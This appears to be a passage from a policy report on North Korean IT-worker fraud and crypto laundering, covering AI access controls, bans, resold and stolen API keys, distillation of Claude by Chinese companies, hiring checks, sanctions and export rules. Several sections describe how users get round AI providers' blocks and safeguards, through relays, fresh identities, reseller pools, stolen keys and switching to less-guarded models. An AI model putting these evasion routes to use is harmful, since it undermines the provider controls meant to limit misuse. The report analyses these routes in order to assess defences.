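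Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The November rule needs no new law because it attaches the licence to the chips a data centre buys rather than to the customer's access to them.

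A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as stopping China from renting chips it can't buy. An IT worker using a chatbot is doing something very different, getting answers that each take only a little computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would extend controls to remote access to items that are already controlled, but since November the control list has had no entry for model weights. That act would therefore probably not affect chatbot accounts unless the bureau put models back on the list.

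The government has, however, shown that it can order a company to cut off access to particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it, but Reuters obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

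Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

For those 18 days the control was complete, because it applied to everybody. A lasting order would require providers to sort customers by nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to do so. Such a check might stop a Chinese officer who signs up under a real name, but it would do much less against an IT worker who has already passed an employer's background check with a stolen American identity.

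### Do blocks and bans work?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in North Korea. Regional blocks rely mainly on where a connection appears to come from, and Anthropic describes users getting around its blocks with foreign phone numbers and services that relay their traffic through another country. When an IT worker remotely operates an employer's laptop at a laptop farm in Arizona, any chatbot session on that laptop also appears to come from Arizona. Many employers also give their programmers paid AI accounts. An impostor on the payroll would get one too, and the provider would see only a legitimate corporate customer.

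A block worked well in one North Korean case. According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, someone created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024 for Contagious Interview, a campaign that uses fake job interviews to infect software developers with malware. The accounts used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated system banned two of the accounts at once, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending any prompts.

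The block depended on the hackers carelessly reusing known addresses, and it did not stop the campaign. Anthropic says the hackers then developed new malware, including OtterCookie, and that outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims. HexagonalRodent, which uses the same malware, later had accounts with OpenAI and Cursor. Losing Claude may have slowed the hackers, but nobody outside the group can say by how much.

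Better-organised users recover quickly from bans. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks the platform used. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The operator had also changed the platform to use more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

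Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of a user in an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This may be a serious obstacle for an ordinary user in Moscow, but the IT workers routinely buy identities, which cost $20 to $200 each according to Nisos.

For a rough estimate, suppose a provider bans a worker's account every month, and each ban costs the worker a day's earnings plus $200 for a new identity. At the Silverstar average of about $113,000 a year, a working day is worth about $435, so 12 bans cost about $7,600 a year, or 7% of earnings. If the worker keeps a second chatbot ready and loses no time, the cost falls to $2,400, or 2%. Providers would have to ban accounts far more often, or all at once, to make AI unprofitable.

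### Resold access and stolen keys

An operative can also avoid signing up by using someone else's API key. Businesses use these keys to connect their software to a model. Each key is a string of characters that works like a password, and requests made with it are billed to its owner. Companies sometimes leave keys exposed in public code or mobile apps. According to Anthropic, criminal groups now hunt for AI keys as a dedicated business and sell them through brokers, who often supply resellers offering discounted access. The resellers use each key until its allowance runs out or its owner cancels it, then switch to another.

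A criminal who uses a stolen key gets free computing power and is harder to identify, because the provider's records show the legitimate owner. In one case, extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Criminals take such keys from Anthropic's customers, so better security at Anthropic alone would not stop them.

Resellers also weaken bans by putting many customers on one account. One reseller account that Anthropic examined served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A provider that bans such an account briefly cuts off all its customers but may never learn who they were.

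The resale market is risky for buyers too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, but it supplied a different model and its software stole customers' login details. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. An IT worker who buys from a reseller risks paying for a weaker model and exposing an employer's code to strangers.

None of the cases in the September 2026 report shows a North Korean IT worker buying resold access. The workers may not have needed it, since they seem to have opened their own accounts easily. But resellers already serve people in countries that American providers block, so stricter account checks would probably lead more operatives to buy from them.

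### Why an impostor's requests look ordinary

An honest programmer and an impostor can send a chatbot the same request, such as "help me respond to this email". In one of the simulated prompts in Anthropic's August 2025 report, the user shares a client's message about expanding a team of developers and asks how best to reply. Nothing in the prompt is suspicious. A request to build a program that steals passwords contains some sign of its purpose, but a fraudulent IT worker's crime is using a false name on the contract, which may never appear in the chat.

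A provider could still look for patterns, but very few of its users are operatives. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot for work, and 10,000 of them are North Korean IT workers, the top of Flare's estimate. The table compares two hypothetical detection methods.

| Method (illustrative) | IT workers caught | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to IT workers |
|---|---|---|---|
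| Judging the requests: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1 honest user in 1,000 | 9,000 | about 100,000 | 8% |
| Matching accounts to known traces: catches 30%, wrongly flags 1 honest user in 1 million | 3,000 | about 100 | 97% |

The first method catches three times as many IT workers, but a provider could hardly ban 100,000 innocent people to do it. It is also unrealistic, since no one can spot 90% of impostors from their emails. Account signals are much more useful. They include the payment card, phone number, connection, and any link to an account or false identity that investigators already know. Anthropic found IT workers on its service this way, and says it has since improved its tools for matching these signals with activity there.

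Providers can learn more from content when they look at an account's whole history. One tailored résumé is not suspicious, but résumés for a dozen people with different names and home towns would be odd for anyone except a recruiter or careers adviser. The automated résumé loops that OpenAI found are one example. The workers can hide this pattern by using a separate account for each invented person, though they then need more identities. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so it has no history to check.

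Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology, where the same question can serve medicine or weapons. Classifiers, which sort requests into allowed and forbidden, could not reliably tell what users intended in highly technical work. Anthropic wants to check people and their institutions before giving them access to its models' strongest biological abilities. That may be feasible for a few thousand laboratories, but it would be absurd to do the same for everyone who uses AI to write email.

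OpenAI counters that the operators "increased their exposure" by using AI at every step, because the company could see how they wrote résumés, recruited helpers and managed their applications. It shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. A chatbot account can also give prosecutors some of the evidence they lack when they have only the facilitator's records.

The benefit depends on who receives the information and how soon. OpenAI does not say whether its tips led any employer to dismiss a worker. If a tip names a worker's false identity, an employer can search its staff for that name, but the tip has to arrive before the worker switches to another identity. Sanctions law also limits how long a provider can watch an account. Once the provider knows that a customer works for North Korea, it would need official permission to keep serving them, so in most cases it has to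 close the account and can no longer see what they do. The workers might then move to a downloaded model, which no provider can monitor.

### Models that are strong at hacking

The case for controlling access is much stronger for models that are unusually good at hacking. Few people need a model that can break into a bank's systems by itself, so a company can check its customers one by one. Substitutes are also harder to find, because open-weight models trail further behind on hacking than on general ability.

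Anthropic does not sell its Mythos models to the general public, and it sells Fable with safeguards that block much of the help a hacker would want. In all but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026, the criminals and spies used its weaker models. The exception involved Fable. But Fable 5 went on sale partway through that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Still, one case suggests that the barriers hold. A Russian-speaking hacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including stealing keys from Anthropic's business partners, and failed every time.

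The exception was an attempt by the Chinese company Zhipu to copy Fable's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, the safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up. Its employees turned to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's restriction therefore protects the public only until a comparable model with weaker safeguards goes on sale.

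Withholding a hacking model, like delaying open-weight models, would do more to protect blockchain programs than to prevent a theft like Bybit's, which began with deception. But such a model might help thieves move through a company's systems after the deception. The published investigations of Bybit and Binance don't show whether better tools would have made that stage faster.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

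The previous version had scored 33%. The new version would have scored 90.5% without the removal and scored 81% with it, so the removal reduced the gain by about a sixth. The effect was probably modest because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the model. Still, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack with many steps that all have to succeed.

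Anyone who downloads Kimi can also try to train the missing knowledge back in. An IT worker would have little reason to do this, but a state hacking unit has the staff to attempt it. Unlike account checks, removing the material makes the model a little less useful to hackers without a company having to identify them.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

A company can also lose control of a model without losing its weights. In distillation, developers ask a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has found seven Chinese companies covertly distilling Claude through false accounts and resellers.

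| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in stressing how much they benefited from its models. The counts don't show how much each company's models gained, and they cover periods too different for a fair ranking.

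Export rules on weights would not prevent distillation, in which a new model is trained on an existing model's answers, because only the answers leave the company. The copied abilities can then appear in an open-weight model that anyone can download, without the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the copied answers contain little on those subjects.

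Zhipu's case is the most closely related to the thefts. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of American models shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's test. It is unknown how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from copying, since Zhipu also does its own research. If much of it did, the weaker safeguards on two American models helped make a capable hacking tool available to anyone, including North Korea.

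Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did some of their copying by secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days. An operative who chose a Chinese chatbot to avoid American companies could have been using Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic could have seen the conversation. Anthropic did see requests from an IT operator working with a Russian defence agency's data, including live passwords for a government database.

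Anthropic has responded by showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful as training material, and by tracing groups of false accounts to the company behind them instead of banning them one by one. In October 2026 members of both parties proposed that NIST, a federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance would help American companies recognise copying, but it would not bind the companies in China that do it.

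Anthropic has seen no attempt to copy the Mythos models, which the public can't use. Withholding a model protects it from copying and direct misuse, but it also prevents small blockchain companies from using the model to find their own security flaws. A company that restricts a hacking model therefore has to decide which defenders can use it, and some of the firms that North Korea robs are too small or too new to be obvious choices.

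## Which measures cut off the money directly?

An operative who loses a chatbot account can open another the same day. It takes longer to find a new person to sign for laptops, a new bank account in a believable name or a new buyer for stolen bitcoin, and AI supplies none of these. Measures that target these people and accounts should therefore work whichever AI model the operatives use. Governments and companies have tried most of the obvious measures but rarely publish figures showing how well they work.

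### Meeting the applicant

In their alert of 31 July 2026, the FBI and its partners in ten other countries advise companies that run online job platforms to review identity documents strictly and require in-person interviews. The FBI has issued advice about the IT workers since 2022, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and in January 2025 it told employers to do as much hiring and onboarding in person as possible.

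The alert also lists warning signs. AI can help hide the ones that depend on language or appearance, but it does little about the ones that depend on money:

| Warning sign in the alert | Could AI help hide it? |
|---|---|
| Profile that reads like a poor machine translation | Yes, easily |
| Video that doesn't match the photo ID | Partly, with an altered photo or a face swap |
| Several people seem to be using one account | Partly, by keeping the writing style the same |
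| Payment account in someone else's name | No |
| Request for payment in cryptocurrency | No |

The eleven governments concede the first row themselves, noting that language models can write convincing profiles.

Face-to-face interviews also force the scheme to find more helpers. Christina Chapman could serve 68 identities from one house because no employer needed to meet the workers in person. If every employer insists on a meeting, the team has to find someone who fits the identity for each job. The teams in the earlier worked example clear $42 million a year from 1,200 jobs. If interviews forced them to have an American act as the face of every job for half the pay, they would clear $30 million, and less if they couldn't find 1,200 willing people.

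In-person interviews probably make it more expensive to hold a job without preventing it, because the teams already send stand-ins to meet clients, and some alter licence photographs to match whoever attends. The alert gives no figures on how many impostors these interviews have caught. Fingerprint checks seem harder to beat, since Flare found a manager who expected to lose a job because of one.

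Employers also decide where the laptop goes. In 2023 the FBI advised them to check that a company laptop's location matches the employee's address. A laptop farm passes that test because the laptop is at the address on file. Handing the laptop over in an office, or at a pick-up point where staff check identity, would be safer. A parcel carrier could also notice laptops from 30 employers going to one house, though it would need a lawful way to warn the employers.

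Employers pay for these checks on honest hires too. Suppose that bringing a finalist to an office costs $500. The four companies in Matthew Knoot's case spent more than $500,000 on checks and repairs, or about $125,000 each. At those costs, the trip pays for itself if at least one remote hire in 250 is an impostor. Few employers can know their own rate. If a bad hire at a cryptocurrency exchange could lead to a $50 million theft, the trip would be worth it even if only one hire in 100,000 was a thief.

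Some of the burden falls on applicants. An office interview is hardest for people who work remotely because they are disabled, look after relatives or live far from any office. Awkward English can suggest an impostor, but it is also common among honest immigrants. Stronger checks also leave more copies of passports in company files, and thieves could steal these for use in the IT worker scheme.

Employers might also become wary of Asian applicants. In the United States it is illegal to reject people on that basis, or to demand extra papers from a new hire because of national origin. It would also be a poor way to find operatives, because more than a million people of Asian descent work in US computing jobs. Even if all 10,000 workers in Flare's highest estimate held such jobs under Asian identities, they would make up less than 1% of that group. Many instead pose as people with names like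 "Jack Long" and "Michael Brown", and some hire Iranians to speak for them. An employer that applies the same checks to everyone avoids most of the legal risk but has to pay for more checks.

### Accounts on freelance sites

A freelance marketplace can see far more than any one client. The eleven governments advise platforms to look for several accounts that share an identity document or internet address, frequent changes of bank details, and unnaturally long hours. In the timesheets that Flare and IBM X-Force studied, the top-ranked worker averaged about 14 hours a day, which should stand out if the worker logs them all on one account. But teams can spread the hours over several accounts, and a family or shared office can also have many accounts on one connection.

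The most useful check is probably whether the name on the freelance account matches the name on the bank account, because the worker has to get paid. Teams get around this check by renting an account from a real person, who receives the money and, according to DL News, keeps 20%. If the account brings in $20,000 a year, the check would cost the team about $4,000.

Payroll companies could run a similar check on salaried staff. Employers paid several workers' wages into Chapman's own accounts, and a payroll company that serves many employers could notice when one account receives pay for several people.

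Companies also remove accounts. In its 2025 report on Jasper Sleet, Microsoft said it had suspended 3,000 consumer email accounts created by North Korean workers. Workers can open a new account in minutes, so the main benefit may be cutting off their contact with employers during job applications. Microsoft did not say how many jobs ended as a result.

The price of a verified account is a rough measure of whether platforms' checks work. If the checks were hard to pass, accounts would cost much more than the $20 to $200 that Nisos found, and investigators who watch these markets could see the price rise.

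### Do arrests shrink the scheme or move it?

Police have raided laptop farms on a fairly large scale. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected farms in 16 states, and in October 2026 it announced that FBI agents had seized about 187 devices in Texas. If each of those devices were a laptop used for a job that cleared $35,000 a year, losing them would cost North Korea about $6.5 million a year, or roughly 1% to 2% of published estimates of the scheme's revenue. The loss would last only until the teams found new jobs.

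CrowdStrike found that the group's activity more than doubled in 2025, which suggests that the first raids did not shrink the scheme, though it might have grown even faster without them. The raids may have pushed the teams toward smaller farms. The Texas agents found fewer than five devices per home on average, while Chapman had more than 90 in hers. Many small farms are harder to find than one large one, and the teams lose less when a small one is raided.

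The teams are also looking for new hosts. According to Greig, the FBI says the teams offer low-income Americans freelance gigs, such as hosting a laptop or attending an interview for someone else, and discuss where to find people "facing financial stress". Prison sentences deter these people only if they know the work is a crime. Warnings on the sites where they look for work might protect more of them than another prison sentence would.

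There is better evidence that the pressure has pushed some of the scheme outside the United States. In April 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that North Korean workers were seeking more jobs in Europe, partly because of US indictments and right-to-work checks. CrowdStrike later found laptop farms serving jobs in Romania and Poland. In March 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned facilitators in Spain as well as in Vietnam, Laos and North Korea.

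Some of the increase in Europe may be growth rather than displacement from the United States. If enforcement had only moved the jobs, the number in the United States would have fallen as the number in Europe rose, but nobody has published counts by country that could show whether it did. Even if every new European job replaced an American one, the teams would earn less, because programmers generally earn less in Europe. If a European job pays $60,000 instead of $100,000 and lasts as long, the state nets $21,000 from it instead of $35,000.

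Enforcement can also make the remaining workers more dangerous, because a worker who expects to lose a job soon has less reason to protect it. From late October 2024, when US enforcement was increasing, Google saw dismissed workers try to extort their former employers more often.

### Sanctions on the people who move the wages

On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced sanctions against those who move the IT workers' pay, covering ten people and one organisation, the First Financial and Technical Development Center.

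Two of the ten are Russian. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026), the Treasury accuses Vitold Obertas of converting nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and at least $1.25 million in other currency since January 2025, and Ilya Boykov of converting $3.5 million in cryptocurrency since 2024. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026) gives the same amounts. Obertas's total is about $3.25 million, slightly less than the $3.5 million in Greig's account. He allegedly worked for Amnokgang, a North Korean company that the Treasury had sanctioned in March.

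The Treasury also said that the networks used AI tools to generate and transfer money. Greig adds that the First Financial and Technical Development Center helped IT workers use AI to get hired. Neither account gives details of the tools, and the sanctions would apply equally if the workers had not used AI.

The sanctions block any property the eleven hold in the United States. People working in Russia or North Korea are unlikely to keep much there, so the effect depends mainly on exchanges and foreign banks that check the US list to keep American business. The Treasury's November 2025 action against North Korean bankers illustrates a weakness of the list. North Korea's First Credit Bank, also called Cheil, was already on it, and the Treasury updated the entry to highlight the bank's cryptocurrency addresses.

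TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Front Companies Laundering Proceeds from Cybercrime* found that wallets Cheil controlled had received more than $12.7 million between June 2023 and May 2025, in payments that looked like salaries. The sanctions on the bank did not stop those payments, because an exchange can't refuse an address that nobody has linked to a listed name. Publishing the addresses lets exchanges refuse payments to the old wallets, but the bank can create new ones in seconds. Some teams avoid wallets altogether. According to the Treasury, workers for another North Korean company, based in Shenyang and Dandong, China, received money through bank accounts held by Chinese citizens.

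### The 45 days after a theft

Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to follow than wages, because the first steps are public. Chainalysis studied how the proceeds of major North Korean thefts moved between 2022 and 2025, in an analysis republished by Asia Times. It found that when the thieves actively launder the money, they usually take about 45 days. The table shows how much the flow of stolen money to each kind of service rises in each period, and who is best placed to stop it. Mixers pool many customers' coins to hide where they came from, and guarantee services hold the money in a deal until both sides have delivered.

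| Days after the theft | Services that receive more of the stolen money | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | DeFi services (up 370%), mixers (up 135% to 150%) | Stablecoin issuers, and DeFi services that can pause |
| 6 to 10 | Centralised exchanges (up 32%), exchanges with limited identity checks (up 37%) | Exchanges that check customers |
| 20 to 45 | Centralised exchanges (up 50%), exchanges with no identity checks (up 82%), guarantee services such as Tudou Danbao (up 87%) | Exchanges that check customers, and police |

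Stablecoin issuers have to freeze stolen tokens within hours, before the thieves swap them for something nobody can freeze. Exchanges have longer, because the first wave of deposits reaches them about a week after the theft. By then, analysts have often labelled the thieves' wallets, so an exchange can hold a suspicious deposit and ask where it came from. Exchanges also have to look at fairly small sums, because North Korean hackers move just over 60% of the money in transfers below $500,000, while other thieves move over 60% in transfers of $1 million or more.

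How much stolen money can be frozen depends heavily on which assets the thieves took. Issuers and others froze about 42% of the Binance money, because much of it was in stablecoins. The hackers who robbed Bybit took ether and related tokens, and ether has no issuer that could freeze it. In April 2025, two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84% of the money was frozen and 27.59% had "gone dark", meaning investigators had lost track of it. They could still trace the other 68.57% but could not stop it from moving until it reached a company willing to freeze it.

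Some companies refuse to help. Zhou's team accused eXch, an exchange that did not ask customers for identification, of processing some of the Bybit money and refusing to cooperate. German police seized its servers on 30 April 2025, 68 days after the theft and well past the 45 days that laundering usually takes. Official requests for evidence from another country take even longer. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil one.

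Thieves also often move the money before the victim discloses the theft, as they did in about 76% of 255 hacks in 2025, according to Global Ledger (2026), a blockchain analysis firm. About half of the stolen money was still unspent, so investigators sometimes have much longer than 45 days to find it. Chainalysis says that some stolen funds lie dormant for months or years, so exchanges need to keep watching for labelled coins long after a theft.

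For DeFi services, the best defence is to pause before any money leaves. In September 2025, attackers gained control of a $13 million account at Venus Protocol, a lending service. A monitoring system had flagged suspicious activity 18 hours earlier. Venus paused within 20 minutes of the malicious transaction and recovered everything within 12 hours. This account comes from Chainalysis, which owns the company that makes the monitoring system. Some services have nobody who can pause them, partly because many users don't want anyone to have that power. Users also object to issuers freezing stablecoins, since a mistaken freeze can lock up the savings of someone who unknowingly bought stolen coins.

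The thieves' main limit at the end of the cycle may be the number of buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day for all their customers. About $3.7 billion of the Binance money escaped the freezes. Laundering it in 45 days, by mid-December 2026, would take $82 million a day, nearly twice the networks' 2025 average. US authorities announced in November that they had seized $1.2 billion of the Binance money, which could leave less to launder if it was not already frozen. Even so, the thieves will probably need much longer than 45 days.

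If buyers are scarce, freezes and arrests could also delay the next theft. Chainalysis thinks North Korea slows its attacks after a big success to concentrate on laundering, and it counted 74% fewer known attacks in 2025, the year of the Bybit theft. But its count may miss many small thefts. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 incidents in 2025 to North Korea and says hundreds of smaller thefts go unreported in mainstream coverage. If North Korean hackers committed all the thefts that investigators blame on them in 2026, they did not slow down much that year, robbing Kelp DAO 17 days after Drift and Binance five weeks after Bitget.

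Launderers can also avoid the blockchain. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) describes proceeds passing through organised crime groups, human intermediaries and cash. Chainalysis acknowledges that it can't see when someone hands over a private key or sells crypto privately for cash. Police have to find those deals through conventional investigation, often in countries whose governments have little interest in helping.

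### Working without the UN panel

Until 2024 the UN Panel of Experts investigated such networks for the Security Council, and its findings could lead to sanctions that bound every UN member. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which replaced it, has no such authority. The team published its first report in May 2025, more than a year after Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. However, Russia and China have no say in what the team publishes.

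The team's second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and IT workers. The team found that at least some of the workers' earnings pay for weapons, construction at home and consumer goods, according to Money Laundering News (2025). TRM Labs notes that many of the Cheil wallet addresses appeared in both the team's work and the Treasury's. The overlap suggests that the team's findings reach sanctions officials, but the United States is a member of the team and may have supplied the addresses itself.

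The team's eleven member countries also issued the July alert. Naharnet's *US, allies warn N. Korean IT workers funding country's weapons program* (2026) lists them as Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. These countries cooperate reasonably well. Reuters reported that Australia and the European Union imposed their own North Korea-related sanctions in October 2026, the same month as the United States. A US bill, the North Korean FAKER Act, would strengthen work with allies on detecting the schemes, according to *11 Nations Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Worker Threat* (2026).

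Most of the eleven countries are where the employers are, but many of the workers live in China and Russia. The alert repeats the UN's demand that every member state send home North Koreans who earn income on its territory. Russia seems unlikely to comply, since The Insider reported in September 2026 that sanctions monitors had found Russia employing thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones.

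## What do these schemes mean for export control strategy?

Some of the governments that pursue North Korea's money launderers also restrict exports of AI chips, but they have kept the two efforts almost entirely separate. North Korean revenue seems to have played little or no part in the 2025 and 2026 debate over AI export rules. The schemes still matter to export controls for two reasons that don't depend on AI. An impostor on a company's payroll can copy controlled military data, and the money helps North Korea buy things that other countries refuse to sell it.

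### Two debates that rarely meet

On 16 April 2026, the US House select panel on China heard calls for stricter AI export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Five days later, two House Homeland Security subcommittees held a hearing on cryptocurrency fraud and extortion, where former FBI cyber official Cynthia Kaiser testified (*Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*, 2026).

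Other work on export controls has also centred on China. At a February enforcement hearing, officials acknowledged that smugglers were taking advanced chips overseas, and lawmakers worried about China's military, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. In August two senators introduced four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from spies, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The November rule on renting chips was not written with fraud in mind either.

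Officials who work on North Korea have noticed its use of AI but haven't asked for AI controls. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that TraderTraitor, the group that robbed Bybit, obtained ChatGPT accounts and, in 2025, accounts with the Chinese AI service DeepSeek. The accounts are more direct evidence of the group's access to AI than analysts' inferences from its thefts, but they don't show what the hackers did with it. None of the team's 11 recommendations mentions AI or chips. The team asks governments to trace and freeze stolen cryptocurrency, send North Korean IT workers home and help employers check applicants.

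Even the US Treasury, which said in October 2026 that the IT workers' networks used AI tools, responded with financial sanctions.

This separation is reasonable for chips, since a few hundred could probably serve the whole IT workforce. It is harder to defend for controlled data, because the workers who earn the wages may also be the ones stealing the data.

### Three impostors at a defence contractor

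On 7 December 2023, two impostors applied for remote software jobs at a Californian company that makes AI-powered equipment for the military, and a third got a job there the following February. *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes the company as a "cleared defense contractor", which means that the government allows it to handle classified information. The indictment, which the Justice Department (2025) announced in June, identifies it only as "Company C".

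The jobs were part of the scheme run by Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, the New Jersey men who later pleaded guilty. The table shows the outcome of each of the three hires.

| Stolen identity | Hired | State the applicant claimed to live in | State the laptop went to | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan Duc N., known as "Jason" | 9 January 2024 | California | New Jersey | $33,757 |
| William D. | 25 January 2024 | Georgia | New York | $26,278 |
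| Christopher M. | 21 February 2024 | Georgia | California | $17,038 |

Each applicant supplied a forged driving licence and Social Security card, and signed a form swearing to be an American citizen. Until two weeks before "Jason" applied, someone using the same identity had worked for a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts, which paid them about $118,000 over ten months.

None of the laptops went to the state where the applicant claimed to live. This can have an innocent explanation, such as a recent move, but anyone who compared the shipping labels with the job applications might have noticed three cases in about six weeks.

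On 19 January Zhenxing Wang logged in to the first laptop and installed software that let someone abroad operate it. From about then until about 2 April, the worker downloaded technical data from the company's servers, including files marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military goods and knowledge. The company fired "Christopher M." on 3 April, and wages for all three identities stopped at about that time. The company had paid the impostors about $77,000 and spent roughly $106,000 more on repairs and legal fees.

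Prosecutors have not said which equipment the files described or where the files ended up, and they charged no one with an arms-export offence. The five counts cover fraud, money laundering, identity theft, damage to computers and breach of sanctions. The sanctions count concerns the supply of goods and services, including banking, to North Korea, and applies only to four overseas defendants. An arms-export conviction requires proof that the accused broke the law wilfully, and a man who hosts laptops may not know which files the worker opens. Fraud also carries up to 20 years in prison, so prosecutors had little to gain from a charge that is harder to prove.

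Pentagon investigators nevertheless treated the theft as an export case. When the two men were sentenced in April 2026, John Helsing of the Defense Criminal Investigative Service said the sentences should deter people who try to "illegally access and export critical defense information", according to the Justice Department.

Prosecutors allege that the group deliberately looked for jobs at cleared contractors, and two applications to the same company on one day suggest the same. The case could still be a fluke, because teams that send hundreds of applications a week will sometimes land at a defence company, and this was one of more than 100 employers in the scheme. 38 North also criticises the sanctions monitors for treating IT workers as part of North Korea's hacking force, because this blurs the line between people who earn wages and people who attack companies. But other teams also seem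 to have sought out defence work in Europe. In 2024 Google's Mandiant unit saw IT workers use 12 false identities to get jobs through recruitment agencies at defence subcontractors and other suppliers to European governments, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

North Korea can put such data to use. The team reports that a reconnaissance satellite North Korea launched in 2023 contained stolen South Korean optical and rocket technology, and that stolen designs helped it develop submarine-launched missiles faster. Hackers rather than hired programmers probably stole most of this material. NK Insider's *North Korea’s new cybercriminals* reports that the US intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment lists filling gaps in weapons technology among the aims of North Korean cyber-espionage.

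### When opening a file is an export

Two sets of US rules apply to exports of knowledge. The State Department's ITAR covers military technical data, and the Commerce Department's rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under either, sending information abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which Commerce calls a "deemed export". CustomsMobile, which reprints trade regulations, has the ITAR definition. The Commerce definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, applies to releases of technology and source code inside the country, but not of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

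The two sets of rules differ over which country receives the export. Under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. Commerce counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If a North Korean became a Chinese citizen and then saw a controlled drawing in an American office, ITAR would treat that as an export to both countries, and Commerce as an export to China alone.

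The worker at Company C was overseas, so sharing military data with them was probably an ordinary export, not a deemed one. Although the laptop never left New Jersey, a licence is required whether the data are shared in person, by telephone or electronically, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Company C had no licence to share the data with a North Korean worker and could not have expected to get one.

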